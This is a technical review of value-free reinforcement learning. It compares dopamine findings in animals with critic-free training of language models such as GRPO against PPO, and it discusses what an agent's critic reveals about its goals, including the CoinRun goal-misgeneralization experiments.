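Researchers looking for a critic in the striatum assume that the brain learns value estimates. Most models of animal choice make the same assumption, with the animal learning a value for each action and choosing by comparing these values. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, review behavioural and neural findings that another model explains with fewer assumptions. In that model, the animal adjusts its policy directly, as REINFORCE does, without learning how much reward an action brings.

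At the junction of the T-maze, a rat that learns values ends up with Q(east) = 0.9 and Q(west) = 0. A rat that learns only a policy stores one number, its preference for east over west. Suppose this preference starts at 0, so the rat turns east half the time, and the step size is 1. The first turn east brings a return of 0.9. Multiplying this by 0.5, the gradient of log π, raises the preference to 0.45. A second turn east raises it to 0.80, and the rat now turns east 69% of the time. The preference isn't an estimate of anything, because it keeps rising with practice even though the amount of food stays the same. Half as much food would slow the rise but not lower its ceiling, so nobody could work out how much food the rat expects from the preference alone.

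Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object that such a learner still needs value in order to learn. The return that follows an action is a single-run estimate of that action's value. The rat cannot use the immediate reward instead, because the turn east earns 0 and the food comes a step later. This requirement is hard to see in many experiments because each choice leads straight to its reward, so the immediate reward equals the return.

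They concede that the estimate is short-lived. The rat uses the return once, to update its policy, and then forgets it. This has a cost in memory, because the rat must remember the whole run until it knows the outcome, whereas a temporal-difference learner can update after every step. A model with fewer settings for the experimenter to fit may therefore demand more of the animal. (A fading trace of recent actions, like the one in the 1983 pole-balancer, is a cheaper substitute.)

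This dispute is partly about words. Bennett's learner has no critic, in the sense of a component that learns a value function, and Fox and Loewenstein do not claim that it does. The learner stores no evaluations, which matters to anyone who hopes to find an animal's evaluations and change them.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

A learner without value estimates cannot calculate a temporal-difference error, so dopamine would need another role. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from each trial. In their experiment, nine thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over several hundred trials, the mice collected the water faster, partly by preparing for it (for instance, by licking early) and partly by reacting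 more quickly when it came.

The researchers fitted two simple models to this behaviour, one that learned values and one that learned a policy by a REINFORCE-type rule. With the same number of adjustable settings, the policy model fitted better. They then built a more detailed model that uses a neural network to control licking. This model calculates its error by comparing how quickly the mouse collected the water with how strongly the network was already driving the mouse to lick when the water arrived. The policy's own output serves as the baseline, so the model needs no critic. Dopamine multiplies the resulting update.

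Extra dopamine should have different effects depending on whether dopamine acts as a learning rate or an error. In this example, the normal learning rate is 0.1, and the table gives the change in the mouse's tendency to repeat what it has just done.

| | After a quick collection (error +0.4) | After a slow collection (error −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal dopamine | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Extra dopamine doubles the learning rate | +0.08 | −0.08 |
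| Extra dopamine adds 0.5 to the error | +0.09 | +0.01 |

If dopamine signals an error, adding more always pushes behaviour in the same direction, whereas if it sets the learning rate, adding more amplifies whatever the animal was already learning from the trial, including learning to stop. To distinguish these possibilities, Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area at times that depended on the mouse's behaviour, using pulses calibrated to match natural responses. Several of the effects contradicted value learning and matched the predictions of the learning-rate model.

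Natural differences between the mice support the same conclusion. Mice with stronger dopamine responses to the water in the first 100 trials tended to be slower to collect it at the end of training (a correlation of 0.81), and the model reproduced this relationship. The early responses did not predict the later dopamine response to the tone, where a learned value should have appeared.

The proposal is harder to reconcile with the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which well-timed bursts of dopamine made rats learn about a light that gave them no new information. A higher learning rate has no effect when the prediction error is zero, so the proposal can explain this result only if the rats still had some error. Results from nine mice that received water regardless of their behaviour also provide little evidence about how animals choose between actions.

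### An error signal that ignores reward

Bennett's learner stores no values but depends on reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal that is value-free in a stronger sense, because it does not depend on reward. This signal, called an **action prediction error**, is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse usually goes left after a certain sound, going left produces a small error and going right a large one.

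Their mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and went to a port on the left or right for a reward. The learning depended on the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Eleven mice with lesions there learned more slowly than ten controls and reached a lower peak. Nine mice that had lost only the dopamine neurons supplying the tail showed the same impairments compared with five controls. AP-5, the drug that blocks one of the main ways connections change, impaired learning when infused into the tail during training, but did not affect mice that already knew the task. An actor would be expected to show this pattern, which Atallah and colleagues had failed to find in the middle of the dorsal striatum.

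Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed or turning angle did not account for most of the decline. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made after the same sound. It grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the response, while dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to them as a reward prediction error should.

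Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the signal drives learning by stimulating dopamine release with a laser, either while a mouse was making its choice or when it learned the outcome. They then measured whether the mouse's choices shifted towards the stimulated action. The effect size in the table, Cohen's *d*, is roughly the average shift divided by its spread.

| Place and time of stimulation | Laser power | Mice | Effect size |
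|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, during the choice | 4 mW | 10 | 1.46 |
| Tail, during the choice | 8 mW | 7 | 2.07 |
| Ventral striatum, during the choice | 4 mW | 8 | −0.19 |
| Ventral striatum, during the choice | 8 mW | 5 | 0.19 |
| Tail, at the outcome | 4 mW | 10 | 0.40 |
| Tail, at the outcome | 8 mW | 6 | 0.05 |

Only stimulation of the tail during the choice had a statistically significant effect. The groups are small, and the measurements are not fully independent because the analysis counts the two sides of a mouse's brain separately (15 and 13 sides in the first two rows). But the effects are large, grow with laser power, and disappear when the location or timing of the stimulation changes.

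A learner with only this signal would repeat itself without improving. Suppose habit alone determines where the rat in the T-maze turns, and it turns east with probability *p*. A turn east raises *p* by α(1 − p), and a turn west lowers it by αp. The average change is

p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

The formula has no term for food, so the rat's habit drifts at random until it settles on one arm. If *p* starts at 0.5, that arm is equally likely to be the empty one. Greenstreet and colleagues also conclude, from simulations and experiments, that action prediction errors cannot support reward-guided learning on their own. They propose that a second system, which learns from reward prediction errors, first makes the rewarded choice more frequent. If that system leads the rat to turn east nine times in ten, the habit moves towards 0.9 and helps to keep the behaviour stable.

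The action prediction error is closely related to the policy gradient. When a softmax policy takes an action, the gradient of log π with respect to that action's preference is 1 − π(a|s), which is also the error in the policy's prediction of that action. REINFORCE multiplies this error by the return, while the tail of the striatum seems to receive the error alone.

In Greenstreet's model, a reward-based system still has to find the right action, which it does by learning values. The tail of the striatum then learns from what the animal does, so it could hold a policy that no critic's error had directly trained.

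### Comparing answers to the same question

Engineers who train language models have gone further and removed the critic. A language model writes one **token** (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus the text so far. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

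PPO trains a critic to predict the reward from any point in the text. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the critic with a comparison. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here *r* is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Every token in answer *i* gets the same advantage. The update is otherwise much like PPO's, with clipping and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

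Suppose the model writes four answers to the question of how many pens there are in three boxes of 12 plus five loose ones. Their rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Answer | First step | Second step | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 + 5 = 41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 + 5 = 42 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 3 + 12 = 15 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 0 | −0.58 |
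| D | 3 × 12 = 32 | 32 + 5 = 37 | 0 | −0.58 |

Answer B begins with a correct multiplication, but GRPO penalises that step as heavily as the faulty addition. A good critic would estimate the chance of success at 0.25 before the first step and at 0.5 after "3 × 12 = 36", since one of the two answers that reached that step was right. With λ = 0, the first step in B would have an advantage of +0.25 and the second an advantage of −0.5.

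GRPO's credit is noisy but not systematically wrong. The correct multiplication also appears in answer A, where it gets +1.73, so across the group the model still becomes more likely to write it. With enough answers, good steps receive more credit than bad ones. The group mean is a baseline, and by the theory of baselines, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The mean includes the answer's own reward, but this only shrinks the answer's advantage, multiplying it by a constant that is three quarters in a group of four.

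Dividing by the standard deviation can do more harm, because it gives more weight to questions on which the scores barely differ. The effect is limited when rewards are right-or-wrong, but Wei and colleagues found a simulated task with continuous rewards where the spread of scores differed between groups by a factor of several hundred and the division hurt performance. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Neither version learns anything from a question if every answer gets the same score.

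*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is usually a second model about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it must make an accurate prediction at every token when only the last token receives a reward. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used GRPO to train the much larger model described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

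In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods still use information about value implicitly. To update a network, training software works backwards through it and calculates how a small change at each point would have affected the result. If text generation were a smooth process with added noise, these backward signals would on average equal the gradient of the value function, which is how much the expected return would change if the state changed slightly. Real models choose discrete tokens, which interrupts the backward calculation, but the attention mechanism connects later positions to earlier ones and still carries part of the signal back. The least signal is lost when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

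The argument depends on replacing a real language model with a smooth approximation, so it remains a hypothesis about why GRPO works on long answers. Even if it is right, the signal exists only during an update and leaves no stored estimate, like the return in Fox and Loewenstein's argument.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave both methods the same objective for the actor, so only the advantages differed. They also varied the batch size, the number of attempts that go into one update. In one set of experiments, a three-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems. In another, a four-billion-parameter model carried out command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores in per cent. "Heavy" and "light" refer to how much PPO's advantages rely on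 the critic's intermediate estimates.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Command line | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 32.0 |
| Command line | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 38.8 |
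| Command line | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 38.5 |

PPO performs better than GRPO when batches are small, but the difference shrinks as batches grow. With large enough batches, GRPO performs better than the version of PPO that relies heavily on its critic, but only as well as the version that relies on it lightly. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but not the bias from PPO's bootstrapping.

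The cosine formula for gradient estimates also predicts where the two methods should cross. With *c* for alignment and ν for noise, as before, the crossover comes at a batch size of

B* = (c²ₚνg − c²gνₚ) / (c²g − c²ₚ)

where *p* stands for PPO and *g* for GRPO. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. A PPO critic with c = 0.8 and ν = 100 is better up to a batch of 1,500. If PPO relies on its critic less, so that c = 0.95 and ν = 200, it stays ahead up to about 7,200.

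Longer runs favour the critic because they make GRPO noisier. In a simulated pendulum task, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch of 4 when runs lasted 5 actions, at 256 when they lasted 25, and only at 65,536 when they lasted 200. In the HalfCheetah running-robot task, PPO that relied lightly on its critic still led at the largest batch when runs lasted 200 actions. The command-line tasks fit this trend, since GRPO needed larger batches to catch up there than in mathematics. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so run length may not be the only cause.

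The comparison changes again when computation is counted. On the command line, PPO with a batch of 128 and an intermediate reliance on its critic matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 hours of processor time instead of 342. Preliminary training for the critic would add about 50 hours to PPO's total, which would still be far below GRPO's. At a batch of 2,048, the methods scored about the same, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation. A critic is therefore worth using when runs are few and each takes a lot of resources. The command-line result is less certain, because each setting there had only one training run.

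### Repairing the critic

The case against critics also depends on how well engineers build them. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes of unstable training. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on these problems, so a much lower score indicates a fault in the method.

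Standard PPO training collapsed, partly because its clipping rule allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute change in probability than common ones. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Limiting the absolute change in probability made training stable, as long as the advantages did not use bootstrapping. When Qi and colleagues set λ to 0.99 as a stress test, training became unstable again, which exposed further faults.

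The critic could predict impossible rewards, below 0 or above 1, so the researchers limited its output to between 0 and 1. Its training target also included its own earlier predictions. A critic can match such a target almost perfectly and still predict the real outcome badly, so they trained it on the final reward alone. The last fault was rescaling advantages to a standard size in every batch, which is common practice. As a model approaches perfect scores, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero. Rescaling keeps the updates large and turns small errors into strong training signals.

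The repaired method, BPCO, needs only one answer per question. Qi and colleagues compared it with a group-based method that generated 16 answers per question. Both methods used the same total number of answers per update. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40,300 problems and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about as well with the other. On open-ended writing scored against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but the group-based method eventually caught up. These comparisons leave out the memory and computation the critic needs, which were among the original reasons for dropping it. But Wei and colleagues still rescaled PPO's advantages in every batch, so their results may understate what a well-built critic can do.

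Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the critic's design in *Bringing Value Models Back*. An ordinary critic reads the text so far and produces a number in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed amount of computation. But judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require working through several steps. In their tests, critics with 14 billion parameters were hardly more accurate than critics with 0.6 billion.

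The *generative critic* writes out its reasoning, then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. Larger versions were more accurate. It picked the most promising of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. In one example, the generative critic rated a correct partial solution at 0.6 and lowered its estimate to 0.1 when the model wrongly rejected a valid solution.

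A critic also needs information about the model whose success it is predicting. GPT-5 is a far stronger model than the trained eight-billion-parameter critic, but its predictions were worse, with a mean squared error of 0.129 against 0.051. GPT-5 can judge whether a solution is on the right track, but it has little information about how often the model being evaluated goes on to finish one. Shan and colleagues improved both critics' predictions by including that model's size and average success rate in the prompt.

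With the generative critic, the policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for a method with an ordinary critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from two tests, and GRPO scored higher on one. Each round of training required about 2.1 times as much computation as with standard PPO. The critic's accuracy improved more clearly than the policy's scores.

### Critics with the answer key

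A critic can use information that the policy does not have. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics the correct answer to each question but gave the policy only the question. Engineers had already done something similar with simulated robots.

Giving the critic extra information does not bias the policy update as long as the critic serves only as a baseline and the information does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the model began to write. Other answers to the same question and their rewards also meet it. The final reward of the answer in progress does not meet it, and a critic with access to that reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

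Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea with a four-billion-parameter model. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the critic had the completed grid. Without the grid, a critic has to determine whether the current position can still lead to a solution, which amounts to solving most of the puzzle. In a task about predicting what programs do, the critic received three other answers and their scores instead of a solution. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, and the critic with the extra information did better than both. Each comparison used only two or three training runs per method. The paper also proposes TETHER, which mixes the group mean with the critic's estimate and gives the critic more weight when its predictions are accurate.

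Better predictions do not always produce a better policy. In the mathematics experiments by Wei and colleagues, a critic given the answer and a worked solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token, while a critic without them explained 53%, but the resulting policies' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic the reference answer helped on their large set of problems. On the small set, it sped up learning, but performance on new problems also began to decline sooner. Giving the critic the scoring rubric for open-ended writing did not help.

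### Agents with no critic to inspect

A model trained with GRPO can be highly capable without ever having had a critic. Rewards shaped its policy, but no separate component learned to predict them. An engineer who wants to know what the model values can examine the policy, the program that scored its answers, and perhaps a record of the scores. The group means in that record show how often the model succeeded on each question by the scorer's standard, but not what the model is trying to achieve. The policy network may have formed value estimates of its own, but the engineer would have to search for them inside that network because there is no separate critic to inspect.

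The return of critics only partly changes this situation. Qi and colleagues use a critic during training and then discard it. Even if developers kept the critic, it might score a text by comparing it with the answer key, if it had one, and the policy never had that key. The critic's estimates could then be accurate but reveal little about the cues that guide the policy.

Engineers can also train a critic for an agent that never had one. Shan and colleagues start their procedure this way, holding the policy fixed while they train the critic to predict its success. A critic added to a finished agent in this way would estimate the agent's likely score, but it would have played no part in forming the agent's behaviour.

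## What a critic reveals about an agent's goals

The situations that an agent's critic scores highest can be a misleading guide to the agent's goals. Even a perfect critic's value estimates combine the reward with the agent's future choices and how its environment works. A learned critic may also depend on different cues than the actor does.

### What values and choices leave open

The value of a state is the average of r + γV(s′). Anyone who knows the values, the policy and how the environment responds to each action can therefore work back to the reward:

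average r in s = V(s) − γ × average V(s′)

Both averages follow the policy's own choices. For the coin-tossing rat in the T-maze, the junction is worth 0.45 and the arms are worth 1 and 0, so the average reward for a turn is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, which is correct. But suppose turning east also gave a reward of 0.5 and turning west a reward of −0.5. The rat turns each way half the time, so the two rewards would cancel and every value would stay the same. V therefore gives only the expected reward under the current policy.

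Action values contain more information about rewards than state values do. In the altered maze, Q(east) would be 1.4 instead of 0.9, and Q(west) would be −0.5 instead of 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that Q determines the average reward for each action in each state, but not the reward for each possible outcome of that action. Suppose an action leads to a left room half the time and a right room the other half. A reward of 1 for entering either room gives the same Q as a reward of 100 for the left room and −98 for the right. The difference matters if the environment changes so that the action always leads left, because the reward inferred from the original Q could then be 1, 100 or any other number.

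A policy reveals less than Q does. The most informative kind is *soft-optimal*, which means that it prefers better actions but still sometimes takes worse ones, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The number β sets how strongly it prefers the better ones. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) / β = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q and V include a bonus for keeping choices varied. The right-hand side is an advantage. If β is 1 and a rat turns east nine times in ten, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.2, so east is 2.2 better than west. East might be worth 2.2 and west 0, or east 102.2 and west 100.

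*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function, exactly one reward function makes the policy soft-optimal and the values correct. The policy alone therefore does not constrain the value function. An observer can narrow the possible rewards by watching agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments that respond differently to the same actions. In favourable cases this determines the reward up to a constant. Even then, behaviour does not reveal the rewards for events that the policy never produces. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this limit in its more general version of the result.

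### Different rewards with the same best policy

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, and they would like to do so without changing what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to guarantee this, called **potential-based shaping**. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, sets it to 0 where the run ends, and replaces each reward r with

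r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A simple example environment has three states, A, B and C. The agent can move from A to B or C, and from B to A or C. The run ends when it reaches C. The original reward is 1 for moving from B to C and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.9. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions of it, one with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2, and the other with Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1.

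| | Original reward | Shaped, Φ(B) = 2 | Shaped, Φ(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A to B | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Reward for A to C | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Reward for B to C | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for B to A | 0 | −2 | −0.19 |
| Value of A under the best policy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value of B under the best policy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Best route from A | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The best route is the same in every column because the potentials of the states along the way cancel. Going from A through B to C adds 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) on the first move and −Φ(B) on the second. Discounting turns the second term into −0.9Φ(B), so the total is −Φ(A), the same as going straight from A to C. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general result that shaping changes the return of every route from a given starting state by the same constant, however the environment works. Ng and colleagues also proved that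 any change to the rewards other than this kind of shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number can make a bad policy look best in some environment.

Someone who saw only the rewards with Φ(B) = 2 might conclude that the agent wants to be in B and dislikes finishing. An agent trained on them still goes straight through B to C. It gains nothing by moving back and forth between A and B, because it receives 1.8 for moving to B and loses 2 for moving back one step later, which the discount reduces to 1.8. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can still carry positive rewards. Only the discounted sum of these rewards is independent of the route.

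Shaping changes the critic too, since each value falls by the potential of its state. With Φ(B) = 2, a perfect critic values A far above B, although the agent always leaves A for B. In the last column, the potential is the original value function, so a perfect critic gives 0 everywhere. Each reward there equals the advantage of the move under the best policy, so the best moves earn 0 and worse moves earn negative rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that this case may be common. People who compare two pieces of behaviour may judge how far each departs from the best choice, and a reward model trained on their comparisons would then approximate an advantage.

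Two learners can behave identically throughout training and still store different values. Wiewiora (2011) proved that raising a learner's initial Q-values by Φ has the same effect on its updates as giving it rewards shaped with Φ. The two learners' Q-values differ by Φ(s) in every state s, but for a broad class of policies the learners choose actions in the same way.

One partial remedy is to search among equivalent rewards for one that people can understand. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, did this by adjusting the potential until as much of the reward as possible was close to zero. On a grid of 100 squares, they added several kinds of shaping, including a random one, to a simple reward for reaching a corner, and recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated human preferences stayed noisy after this processing,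 which suggests that they contained errors as well as shaping.

Shaping preserves the differences in value between actions in the same state. At B, moving to C is better than moving back to A by 0.19 in every column. But shaping can change how different states compare, including which situation has the highest score.

### The coin, the wall and the far right

A developer usually knows the reward used in training, but has a harder time finding out which features of a situation the critic depends on and whether the actor depends on the same ones. Langosco and colleagues made the first direct comparison, using CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and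 ran to the end.

To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which parts of an image most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin.

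They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor aiming for that peak would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. That conclusion would have passed the obvious test, since it correctly predicts that the agent will ignore a coin in the middle of a level, but it fails when the wall no longer blocks the way. The goal "move right" fits the actor's behaviour better.

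Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and the critic most readily learn different patterns. This is plausible because the two had different tasks. The critic had to estimate how soon the reward would come, and the wall was a good sign that it was near. The actor had to choose which way to move, and right was nearly always correct, whatever lay ahead. In training, the agent could never get past the wall, so neither part received feedback there. The actor also couldn't use the critic's value estimates when it ran past the wall, because PPO uses the critic only during training.

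The drop in the critic's estimate beyond the wall is weaker evidence than the 950 images. The critic had never encountered that place, so the drop may reflect unfamiliarity more than the critic assigning a high value to the wall. But this interpretation doesn't affect what the actor did, and the actor could have simply run right even if the critic had learned the true values.

Other researchers have repeated the behavioural result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained on the standard levels again ran to the end and typically ignored the coin. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) found the same fault in a standard agent after 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The mismatch between actor and critic has received less attention, and the evidence for it still seems to come from the original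 experiment.

The training reward gives an agent little reason to prefer the coin over the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* quantifies this. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in only 1% of training levels, an agent that always heads for the end loses at most 0.01 on average, a loss that imperfect training may never correct. In practice, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

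### Separate networks for actor and critic

An agent that plays from images first turns each image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and calculates its policy and value estimate from that list. The actor and critic can share one representation or have one each. Two designs from 2021 used separate ones. Phasic Policy Gradient, by Karl Cobbe and colleagues, alternates PPO updates with a phase in which the actor's network also learns to predict value from a larger batch of data, with a penalty for changing the policy. Raileanu and Fergus also separated the networks. Both groups found that agents learned from less data and did better on new levels. The explanations at the time were that the two sets of updates no longer interfered with each other, and that a critic can reuse the same data more often than an actor can before overfitting.

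A further reason, proposed by Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the actor and critic need different information. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and measured how much information each representation contains about four things. The table shows how these amounts changed when PPO agents had separate actor and critic networks instead of a shared one.

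| Information in the representation | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects one part at a time. Accepting a defective part ends the run. Suppose each correct decision earns a reward of 1, future rewards are not discounted, and the agent makes no mistakes. If two more parts remain after the current one, the value is 3 whether the current part is good or defective. The critic's most compact representation is therefore the same for both situations. The actor has to tell them apart, but it can ignore how many parts remain.

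An actor that received only the critic's compact representation could not tell good parts from bad ones. Its best option would be to reject everything, which at least keeps the run going. A shared network of limited size may therefore be unable to fully serve both the actor and the critic.

The number of remaining parts also varies between levels, so information about value tends to identify the level. An actor can use this information to memorise the training levels, with rules such as "if there are three parts on the line, reject the triangle". Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much better an agent does on its training levels than on levels in general. The bound grows with the square root of the information the actor's representation holds about the level and shrinks as the number of training levels rises. Separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as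 many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the benefit of separation.

The 37% rise in the actor's information about value is surprising, because an actor does not need this information and nothing in PPO trains a separate actor to predict value. Garcin and colleagues concluded that the critic influences which data the agent collects, and so led it to situations that contain more information about value. They compared the information in the actor's representation with the information in the images themselves. The information in the images had increased, while the share that the actor extracted hardly changed. If the critic had instead trained the actor, through the advantages, to extract more of this information, that share should have risen.

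This is consistent with the rule about baselines, because that rule does not cover noise in a finite batch or bias from bootstrapping. The influence can hurt performance. When the researchers gave the critic an extra task that made its representation reflect differences in value, the agent collected images with more information about value but generally performed worse.

Separating the networks makes an agent's goals harder to infer from its critic, because the critic's network may represent a cue that the actor's does not. With a shared representation, both can use the cue, but they may still use it differently. The data bias can also lead an agent to keep visiting certain situations partly because they helped the critic learn, even if it does not pursue them as goals.

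### Estimates that miss the turning point

Language models pose a different problem, because their critics may hardly respond to the steps that decide whether an answer is correct. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this **Value Flattening**. They took 64 answers to mathematics problems by a four-billion-parameter model and had the model finish each answer 128 to 256 times from each of 19 points. The share of correct endings is a good estimate of the true value at each point. This share often rose or fell sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way.

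During PPO training, the critic became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones overall, but its estimates varied less within each answer. Such a critic can indicate that the model will probably fail a question, but not where in the answer it goes wrong.

Li and colleagues identify two causes. The first comes from the way developers usually train the critic. The only reward comes at the end, so when γ and λ are both 1, every position in an answer has the same training target, R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If v̄ is the average of the critic's estimates v over the answer, the average squared error splits into two parts:

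average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v

Suppose the critic gives 0.2 for the first half of an answer and 0.8 for the second half, and the answer turns out to be correct. The mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, where 0.09 is the variance of the two estimates. A flat estimate of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, even if the model's chance of success did rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

Averaged over enough answers, the squared error is lowest when every estimate equals the true value, so this penalty does not make flat estimates the best overall. It matters because training data is limited and because of the other cause, that the critic's inputs at neighbouring positions are almost the same. They differ by a single token, so they produce similar activity in the network and similar updates. Thousands of these updates push the neighbouring estimates in the same direction.

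The effect also appears outside language models. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The true value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. As Li and colleagues enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate.

Their remedy is to train the critic only at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. This reduced the error in the critic's estimates at the first three points by 36%, 11% and 21%. The smaller model averaged 45.6% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. The scores were closer with an eight-billion-parameter model, at 50.5% for the new method, 48.5% for PPO and 47.9% for GRPO. When the three points were chosen at random, the smaller model averaged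 only 36.6%, so the spacing of the points seems to matter as well as their number.

A flat value estimate is therefore poor evidence that an event is unimportant to the agent. The agent may depend heavily on a step that barely changes its critic's estimate.

### Changing one thing at a time

We can learn more from a critic by altering a situation and watching how its estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this with an agent trained by PPO for 10 billion steps on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls.

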